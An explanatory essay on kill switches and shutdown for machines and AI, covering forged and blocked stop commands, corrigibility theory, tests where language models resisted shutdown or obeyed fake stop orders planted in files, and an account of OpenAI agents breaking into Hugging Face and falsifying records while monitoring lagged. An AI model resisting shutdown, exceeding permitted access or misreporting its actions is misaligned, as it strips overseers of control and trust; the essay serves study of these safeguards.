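Broader measures disrupt more innocent users, so Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Officials also need a way to check that it worked.

A narrow restriction is possible only if someone has built the means to apply it in advance. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. The government later reversed the order.

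Gentler measures also leave a suspect system running. Throttling works well against harm that builds up with each action, such as bad refunds, but an agent can leak a password in a single message. A backup model from the same developer may follow the same malicious instruction, and if it uses the same access keys, an intruder who stole them can still use them.

### The objection from complexity

Engineers who prefer a plain cut-off reply that a fallback has more parts that can fail. Suppose a cut-off needs three parts to work, a fallback such as pulling over needs 20, and each part independently fails once in 1,000 uses. The cut-off then fails about 0.3% of the time and the fallback about 2%.

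A cut-off can cause harm even when it works, by leaving a car stopped in fast traffic. If every failure causes harm and a successful pull-over never does, the pull-over is safer when a dead stop has more than about a 1.7% chance of causing harm. That chance is close to zero for a robot arm inside a cage, so the cut-off is safer there, but it could easily be above 1.7% for a car on a busy freeway.

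The risk of attack weakens the case for a fallback over an immediate stop, because every sensor and network link the fallback uses is another possible way in. If an intruder makes an obstacle 40 metres away appear to be 70 metres away, the monitor in the earlier example will let the car drive past the point where it can stop in time. Someone who only wants to cause a traffic jam could try to trigger the fallback, for instance by cutting the link to the cars.

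Runtime assurance doesn't remove this problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the monitor and baseline controller run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *S3A* (2012) adapts the design to deal with malware by moving the monitor and baseline controller onto a separate chip and checking the timing of the main computer's tasks for signs of an intruder. The separate chip applies the same principle of independence to a safeguard that steers or brakes instead of cutting the power.

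The cut-off is the better choice for saws, robot arms and radiotherapy machines, and for an AI agent editing a spare copy of some software, where stopping only causes a delay. Aircraft in flight, ventilators and payment systems need a fallback because stopping them immediately would itself cause harm. Cars need both, since an immediate stop is dangerous at 30 metres per second but may be the safest option at walking pace. A sensible design would make the car brake or pull over first, and cut the power to the wheels if it had not stopped within a set time or if someone might be underneath it. Firefighters would still need a way to move the car afterwards.

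## The case against remotely operated kill switches

A remote kill switch needs a communication link, someone authorized to use it, and a component in the machine that carries out the command. Security engineers object that an attacker can target all three, and that anyone who gains control of a fleet-wide switch can stop the whole fleet. Someone who steals the password to a remote switch may be able to stop ten thousand machines from another continent, while a vandal misusing the emergency stop buttons in a factory has to walk up to each machine.

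The objection applies to a controlled fallback as well as a plain cut-off if an outside command can trigger it. It is also relevant to current proposals for AI. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that a member of the US Congress introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026, two months after the AI Kill Switch Act.

### An off switch in every home

One of the fullest statements of the objection concerns electricity meters. Around 2010, energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with a remote off switch. They wanted the switch mainly so that they could move customers who did not pay to a prepaid tariff without court orders and home visits. In the 2010 paper *Who controls the off switch?*, the security engineer Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that the switch created a new way to black out a country. Until then,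 an attacker had to damage power stations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended.

In their scenario, an intruder takes over the control centre, switches off the supply at every meter, and locks the energy company out so that it cannot reverse the command. Electricians then have to go from house to house. Some people die of cold or because medical equipment fails, and others electrocute themselves trying to bypass their meters. Replacing tens of millions of meters takes years. The intruder could be a hostile state, a blackmailer or a former employee. A bad software update could have much the same effect.

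This was a warning about what could happen, not an account of something that had. The real cases are smaller.

### Four cases

A car dealer in Austin, Texas, fitted the cars it sold on credit with devices that could disable the ignition or sound the horn if a buyer missed payments. In 2010 a man who had lost his job there logged in through a colleague's account and used the system on more than 100 customers' cars. Some drivers could not get to work, and others had their horns go off at night. The devices could keep a parked car from starting but could not stop a moving one, so nobody crashed. The system accepted his commands because they came from a valid account, so he did not need to break any encryption or find a flaw in the software.

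The Polish railways use a radio signal that makes every train in range brake automatically. On 25 and 26 August 2023, somebody broadcast it in the north-west of the country and halted more than 20 trains. The signal is an old analogue one that carries no proof of who sent it. This lets a driver who sees an obstacle on the line send it without logging in, but it also let an unauthorised person trigger the failsafe, which worked as designed. Nobody was hurt, and trains were running again within hours.

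American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes when the driver sends a command. According to SecurityWeek, the link neither verifies who sent a message nor encrypts it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed the flaw (CVE-2025-1727) in July 2025. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. An attacker would have to be within radio range, and CISA knew of no one who had exploited the flaw.

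The repair has been slow. The researcher Neil Smith first reported the flaw in 2012, but SC Media reports that the Association of American Railroads disregarded it unless someone could prove it in real conditions. The flaw lies in a protocol that several manufacturers share, so no company can fix it alone. Siemens says it plans no software fix for its devices. According to Particle News' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, the association intends to replace the link with a protocol called IEEE 802.16t by 2027, about 15 years after Smith's first report.

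The Triton malware is more alarming, although it did not involve a kill switch in the strict sense. In 2017 intruders reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system, and put their own code into the controllers. The controllers shut down in June and again in August, and investigators found the malware after the second shutdown. A consistency check had detected a mismatch between duplicate processors and put the system into its safe state. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute.

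Nobody outside the group knows for certain what the intruders wanted. Unplanned shutdowns are expensive, but causing one would have been an odd goal for so much work, and many analysts think the intruders were preparing to disable the protection before causing an accident. Each controller had a physical key that could lock it against reprogramming, but staff had left the key in the position that allowed changes.

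The first two cases show that forging a stop command can take very little skill. No one died in any of the four, though, and in Saudi Arabia the failsafe may have prevented a disaster. The four cases are better evidence against badly protected switches than against remote switches in general.

### The dispute over chips

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require makers of advanced AI chips to verify where exported chips are, to catch smuggling to China. That summer China's regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in its products. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post in August.

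Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the engineers' objection that anyone who learned to operate a switch built into a chip could disable CT scanners, air-traffic radar and driverless cars, which all run on the same chips. Good security layers safeguards so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and a hardware kill switch creates such a weakness. Nvidia rejects the comparison with the remote-wipe feature on phones, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it. It instead compares a chip kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which is much like the arrangement the Texas dealer's customers had.

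Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper chip, is weaker. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but let the government recover the keys and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could evade the government's access and still have the encryption. His finding is a good reason to doubt controls that officials build into other people's hardware. But Clipper wasn't designed to turn anything off, and Blaze's method let users evade the control without letting them hijack it.

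Supporters of the bill reply that it does not involve a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, describes checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The method locates a chip to within about 50 miles. The owner would run the software, which could not slow the chip down or turn it off, even if somebody moved the chip to a forbidden country.

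The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is still concerned because the Senate's original version also told officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would in effect mean a kill switch. An attacker could then disable the chips in a hospital or power plant that lacks a proper backup. The group also doubts that timing signals can locate chips reliably.

The version of the bill that Huizenga put forward in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), says that nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one under another power, and it leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. This later wording does not go as far as CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

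CAIS Action Fund does not want kill switches either. The two sides disagree about location checks, and Nvidia's side now has a somewhat weaker case against the checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, to use Nvidia's tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

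A channel that only reports a machine's location is much less dangerous than one that accepts commands. An intruder who breaks into a reporting channel can steal or falsify locations but cannot stop a hospital scanner. This is true only if the channel's software can do nothing except report locations, and anyone who can send a machine new software can usually disable it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the update was not designed as a kill switch.

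### Forged stops and blocked stops

An attacker can misuse a shutdown mechanism by forging a command to halt the machine or by blocking a genuine one. The Polish signal is easy to forge because it is easy to send. Adding passwords and approvals would make forgery harder but also create more steps for an attacker to obstruct or a tired employee to get wrong.

Engineers can adjust how hard it is to forge or block a stop by using several channels and choosing how many must agree. If any k of n channels can stop the machine, an attacker must control k channels to forge a stop or silence n − k + 1 to block one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of channels, raising k makes a stop harder to forge but easier to block.

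Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling each channel, independently of the others, and can make a controlled channel either send a stop or stay silent. If either of two channels can stop the machine, the chance that the attacker can forge a stop is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Blocking a genuine stop requires control of both channels, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.01%. If two of three channels must agree, forging and blocking each require control of at least two, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

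| Arrangement | Chance of a forged stop | Chance of a blocked stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can stop the machine | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of three, all open to the same attack | 1% | 1% |

The second arrangement is the obvious choice for a robot arm in a cage, because an unnecessary stop does little harm. The two-out-of-three arrangement is better suited to a motorway full of driverless cars.

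The last row assumes that all three channels run the same software and that the attacker can get in only through a flaw in it. In that case, anyone who can take over one channel can take over all three, so voting gives no protection. This is a common-cause failure triggered by an attacker. Even if only a tenth of the 1% risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance of either kind of attack with two-out-of-three voting rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and the shared flaw accounts for around four-fifths of that.

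The safety controllers in the Triton case had three processors that voted in this way. The voting protected well against one broken processor, but much less well against someone using the workstation that programmed all three.

### Signatures, approvers and delays

The most obvious remedy is to sign each command. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the machine checks the code before acting on it. The message also includes a counter or the time, so that an attacker cannot record a genuine stop command and resend it. Signatures would have prevented the Polish attack and would remove the American weakness, but they would not have helped in Texas, because the dealer's own system would have signed the former employee's commands.

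Signing also requires someone to protect the keys. If an attacker steals the only signing key, the machines will follow the attacker's commands, and the rightful operator may have no way to revoke the stolen key. Anderson suggests building a second verification key into each meter and keeping the matching secret key in a vault. Microsoft does something similar for Windows updates. A backup key helps less if the thief is an employee with access to the vault. Keys can also expire or go missing, in which case a genuine stop command fails.

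Another remedy is to require several people to approve a stop. Borrowing from the control of nuclear weapons, Anderson proposes that an energy company should need the regulator's agreement to take over a rival's meters after an attack. If three officials are each unreachable 5% of the time, requiring all three to approve would prevent a stop about 14% of the time, while requiring any two would prevent it only 0.7% of the time. Requiring only two would still force an attacker to deceive or impersonate two people, which is harder than one unless both rely on the same false readings.

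Delays and rate limits are cheap and effective when nothing is urgent. Anderson recommends that a meter give its owner 14 days' notice before it moves to the prepaid tariff, so that everyone would notice a mass attack before any power was cut. The regulator's equipment could also limit takeovers of customers' accounts to a few thousand a day. At 4,000 a day, a thief with the regulator's key would need 1,000 days to capture a company with four million customers. Staff trying to rescue those customers would need just as long, so the limit must have an override, which somebody then has to protect. Neither measure is much use for stopping an AI agent that can do its damage in minutes.

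### Local switches and timers

A remote attacker cannot trigger a switch that works only on the spot. Nobody could have disabled 100 cars in Texas or stopped 20 trains in Poland if they had needed to visit each one. A machine tool with a worker beside it has little need for any other kind of switch. But local switches are slow when many machines fail at once. If an update makes 1,000 driverless cars ignore red lights, the company cannot wait for someone to reach each car. Local equipment also depends on people using it properly, as the key in the Saudi plant shows.

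A compromise is to allow remote stops but let someone on the spot undo them. This suits a householder whose heating has gone off, but not a machine that has to be stopped because of what its user is doing. Anderson notes that giving every household an "on" button would also let people avoid paying for electricity. Prepayment meters already partly solve this with a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough to last a typical British home two or three days, which the customer can release by pressing a button.

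A timer stops a machine that no longer receives a regular approval signal, as the European machinery rules already require for remote-controlled machines. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND to apply the idea to AI chips. Each chip would have a licence for a limited amount of processing, and its owner would have to renew the licence periodically.

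A timer that stops the machine unless it keeps receiving approvals works well against attackers who block stop commands. They cannot keep the machine running by jamming the link, and have to forge new approvals instead, which is difficult if the approvals are signed. But an attacker who wants to stop the machine no longer needs to forge a command, because jamming the link or cutting a cable is enough. The approval server also becomes a target, since disabling it would eventually halt every machine that depends on it.

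A longer interval between approvals gives staff more time to repair the server but leaves a dangerous machine running for longer. Suppose chips have 30-day licences that expire on different days, and each chip requests a new one only when the old one runs out. A three-day server failure would then stop about a tenth of them. If every chip instead renewed its 30-day licence daily, the same failure would stop none, but a chip whose licence officials had decided not to renew could keep working for up to 30 days. A timer that long may be good enough against smuggling but is far too slow for a sudden emergency.

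### Whether a given switch reduces risk

A switch reduces risk overall if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

N × W × H > F × D

Suppose that each year there is a 0.2% chance that the machine becomes dangerous and nothing else would stop it in time, and that the switch would then work 90% of the time, even if an attacker tried to block it. Suppose also that there is one forged or mistaken stop every 50 years on average. Such stops would be about 11 times as frequent as useful ones, so the switch is worth having only if the harm a useful stop prevents is more than about 11 times the harm a forged or mistaken one causes.

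D depends heavily on how many machines one command can stop, as the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan suggest. Dividing a fleet into groups with separate keys and different software reduces D but slows a genuine shutdown of the whole fleet. Anderson similarly argues that in Britain, three makes of meter and six energy companies could produce 18 different systems, which might limit the spread of an attack.

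F should include only the stops that the switch makes possible. If an intruder who has taken over a carmaker's update server can already disable every car, sending a stop command through that server adds little new danger, but sending it through a separate, badly protected radio link adds a lot.

The result of the sum depends on the machine. In electricity meters, the switch mainly saves money on debt collection, while D could be a national blackout. Anderson proposes that companies facing a power shortage should instead raise the price from, say, 15p to 150p per unit for two hours, which would persuade most households with batteries to use them. In a data centre that only trains AI models, an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, so even a switch that staff rarely need may be worthwhile. Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against one switch in every chip, wherever the chip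 is used, and weaker against a switch that a data centre's owner installs for that building.

An operator can measure several of these quantities. Outside testers can try to forge a stop command or block a real one, and drills on part of a fleet can show how often a genuine command works and what breaks when the machines halt. Logs record past false alarms. N is much harder to estimate, especially for advanced AI systems, because there have been few emergencies to count. People who expect an AI system to need stopping soon will accept a switch with a considerable risk of misuse, while those who think such an emergency unlikely will see the switch mainly as a new target for hackers.

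## Whether an AI system can be relied on to accept shutdown

Unlike a train, which does nothing to avoid its own brakes, an AI agent that can plan might work around an off switch if it predicts that someone will use the switch before the agent finishes its task. Some AI researchers therefore argue that a switch is not enough, and that developers must also build systems that will let people use the switch.

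The argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its designers had asked it to do. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch makes success more likely. The same is true of a system working on a cure for cancer or calculating the digits of pi. The argument does not assume that the system fears death or has a built-in drive to survive.

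Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes. Staying on would help with some of its goals but frustrate that one, so nobody can tell whether it will resist shutdown without knowing how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that people who use the argument to predict catastrophes would have to show that systems would resist even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the systems' other goals too. These objections are fair, but designers still have to give a system the right goals and check that it has them.

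### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. The system must not deceive or manipulate them, and if its shutdown button breaks, it should repair the button or at least tell someone.

They study a simple case, an agent that has a shutdown button and always picks the action with the highest expected score. The designers need a scoring rule under which the agent will:

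- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it, or get anyone else to press it
- create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise do its normal job well

An obvious rule is to score the agent on its job unless someone presses the button, and after that to give it a fixed number of points for shutting down. The trouble lies in choosing the number. Suppose the job is worth 10 points and the programmers are 50% likely to press the button. By misleading them, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, at a cost of 1 point from its score for the job. Its expected scores are then:

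| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Suppose an AI agent expects to earn 10 points by doing its job, or a set number of points by shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutdown earns 2 points, the agent does best by keeping people away from the button. If shutdown earns 20, it does best by getting itself switched off, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm on purpose to make the programmers press the button. If shutdown earns 10, it has no reason to interfere either way. But the designers can get this result only by matching the shutdown points to what the agent expects from its job, and an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to use resources to repair it.

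Designers could instead penalize the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reply that the agent would still gain from finding a trick that the penalty's wording did not cover. They concluded in 2015 that the problem was unsolved, and Nayebi (2026) still starts from their five conditions.

### Safe interruption

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and if the robot is outside, a person has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

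One way to keep interruptions from distorting what a robot learns is to treat them as temporary overrides of its actions, which its learning method should ignore. Q-learning, a standard method, already does this. It values each step as if the robot will take the best available action next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so interruptions do distort what it learns, but a small change to the method fixes this.

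Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, able to learn the best behaviour in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This is evidence against the claim that very capable systems must resist shutdown. However, the proofs require the agent to explore its surroundings, so a press of the button must at first have some chance of not working, and the chance that it works can rise only gradually towards 100%. Few engineers would accept that in an emergency stop. The results also assume that the designers gave the agent the right rewards for its job.

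### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead make the machine unsure of what people want. The robot in their model aims to benefit a human but does not know exactly what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

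0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it waits, and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more because she knows something the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options when the human always chooses well, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

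People do make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

When the error rate e exceeds one third, waiting is worth less than 4, the expected value of bypassing the switch. At 40%, waiting is worth 3.2, so a robot that maximises expected value will bypass the switch.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is her error rate, so it bypasses the switch once e exceeds about 9.5%. At 99% the limit is about 2%. Bypassing the switch is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong will also bypass the switch when a competent engineer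 tries to use it.

Later work extends the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs it holds and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human sometimes errs, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Uncertainty alone does not ensure that a system will accept shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose designers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question, while still resisting attempts to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot aims for the human's real benefit and treats her use of the switch as evidence about that benefit. It is hard to build a real system that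 meets both assumptions.

### If an attacker holds the switch

The same calculation applies if someone steals the switch. An attacker who stops every good action and allows every bad one is equivalent to a human with an error rate of 100%, so waiting is worth 8 − 12 = −4. Suppose the robot assigns probability q to such an attacker holding the switch, and otherwise trusts the operator completely. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12q, and the robot should ignore the switch once q exceeds one third. If the attacker would instead stop every action, waiting is worth 8(1 − q), and the threshold is one half.

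A robot built to serve its owner has good reason to ignore a kill switch that it believes an unauthorized person controls. An attacker can exploit this without touching the switch, by convincing the robot that the switch has been stolen so that it ignores a genuine command. A robot that obeys every command from the switch is immune to that trick, but it will also obey a thief who has the switch.

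Orseau and Armstrong say a robot should accept interruption only in ways its designers specify, such as a digitally signed message. This safeguard fails if someone steals the signing key. An intruder might also replace the robot's software, including whatever made it accept shutdown, and then only a cut-off outside that software will still work. Corrigibility is therefore a useful addition to an independent switch, but cannot replace it.

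### Automatic shutdown at a capability threshold

Conitzer suggests making shutdown the AI system's main goal. The operators would keep the off switch out of easy reach and give the system a second goal of being useful. A system too weak to reach the switch would do useful work, while one capable enough to be dangerous could reach it and would turn itself off.

He pictures two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one inside the other. The system works in the inner one, which is deliberately weak, and the off switch is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. They then make sure that the system could use any dangerous ability to reach the switch. If they worry about the system gaining free access to the web, they can set up a web page that shuts it down on the first visit, and tell it the address. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they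 can give it access to the switch for solving puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

Unlike the off-switch game, this approach does not require anyone to judge correctly when to stop the system, or to be willing to turn off something profitable. But the designers have to think of every dangerous ability in advance. Conitzer himself also worries that the system might do great damage to ensure its own shutdown, or delay shutting down because it was trained to finish every task. People might also come to depend on a system that one day turns itself off.

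A more ordinary problem is that the developers could respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system. Conitzer notes that this would make the failsafe pointless, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to do it. The proposal is also purely theoretical so far.

### Tests on real models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen leading AI models a list of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models interfered with the shutdown, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

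The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

One objection is that the original prompts gave the models conflicting orders, because they set a task to finish without saying that shutdown mattered more. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance came from a single model once the instructions were clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that three models stopped resisting when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The models also stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them,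 which is hard to explain if they were trying to preserve themselves.

These objections weaken the case that today's models care about survival, but they are less reassuring to an operator, who cannot count on finding the right words in an emergency. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that models in Schlatter's study resisted more often when the command to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, than when it was in the user's message. Most developers would probably have guessed the opposite. *The Law of Stop* also notes that a model's output does nothing until another program carries it out. An operator who can halt that program does not need the model's cooperation, as long as the model cannot tamper with it.

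Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used more realistic situations. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut each off at ten points, and inserted one of six messages telling the agent to stop. Seven models then continued from there, and each could check whether the message carried its operator's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work.

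In most failures on the two sets of coding tasks, the model kept issuing commands. When one message ordered Kimi K3 to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developers' recordings, about 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the message was genuine. Nearly a fifth of the failures in these recordings may have been confusion, since the model accepted the request but picked the response for a delay.

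The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these they hid a fake stop order in a file or query result that the agent read during its work, so that the right response was to ignore it. On the harder set of tasks, the results were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a fake order, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
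| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check who sent an order to stop, those that obeyed genuine orders most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. An attacker could have stopped Gemini most of the time by planting a sentence in a file. Adding a check reduced failures to stop for every model except DeepSeek, whose failures rose slightly, which could easily be due to chance. But the models given the check also received clear instructions about who the operator was and how to stop, and these may account for part of the improvement.

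The owner of a website under attack from somebody else's AI agent has no signature that the agent will trust, and can only put text on the site and hope that the agent reads it and stops. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built KillBench to test whether this works. It has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data, worded to get past a model's usual refusals. They tried four kinds of stop message, including a hidden command and a legal warning, and four kinds of agent. One kind of agent had instructions to ignore any such message, and another ran on a model without safety training.

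Text on a website is a poor kill switch for AI agents. The messages Lee and colleagues tested stopped some agents, but not reliably, and the results depended heavily on the model. When they ran 250 harmless tasks, every type of message also disrupted legitimate agents. Real results would probably be worse, because the researchers made sure each agent saw the message on the second web page it visited, and a real agent might never open the right page.

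### Noticing in time

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, tested whether people would notice a problem in time to use a switch. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The people who handled later alerts did not grasp how serious the problem was.

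According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, they took the affected system offline, then resumed evaluations two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, connected the warning signs, and staff shut the intruders out. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and began stopping the evaluations. It linked them to the break-in the next day, about three weeks after the June alert and nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI believed it had shut down every version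 of the models involved by 23 July, but later found one more and stopped it on 29 July.

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI that around 1,200 agents had coordinated and none had alerted a human. Some had falsified records of what they did. Casar (2026) also objected that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the full history may be longer.

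The delay came mostly from failing to recognise the danger and deciding to let the work continue. A more obedient model would not have helped, because nobody had told the agents to stop. A government power to order a shutdown, such as the AI Kill Switch Act would create, would have helped only if officials had known what was happening.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

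In June, the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule is a clear improvement, but software can do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack. If they were spread evenly over three days, the agents would have produced about 120 in 30 minutes. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, which would bring the total to about 240.

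OpenAI is therefore working on a system to end an evaluation if staff do not respond quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that people make the decision for now. OpenAI eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, with milder responses for lesser ones. Automatic shutdown is easy to justify for an internal evaluation, where a false alarm wastes only some computing time and a few hours' work. It would be riskier for a model that hospitals or banks rely on, because anyone who learned how to trigger the alarm could cut them all off at once.

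## Who should have the power to order an AI system shut down

A developer can usually turn off a model that runs on its own servers. People disagree about who should make the decision when the developer does not want to turn the model off or has not noticed that it should. Some American politicians would leave the decision to the developer. Others would let the government order a shutdown, either on its own authority or only with a judge's approval.

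### Leaving it to the developer

The developer knows its system best. Its engineers can act within minutes and often pick a narrow measure, such as blocking one customer, while an official might only know to ask for a full shutdown. Some companies also sell kill switches to businesses that use AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account.

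The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

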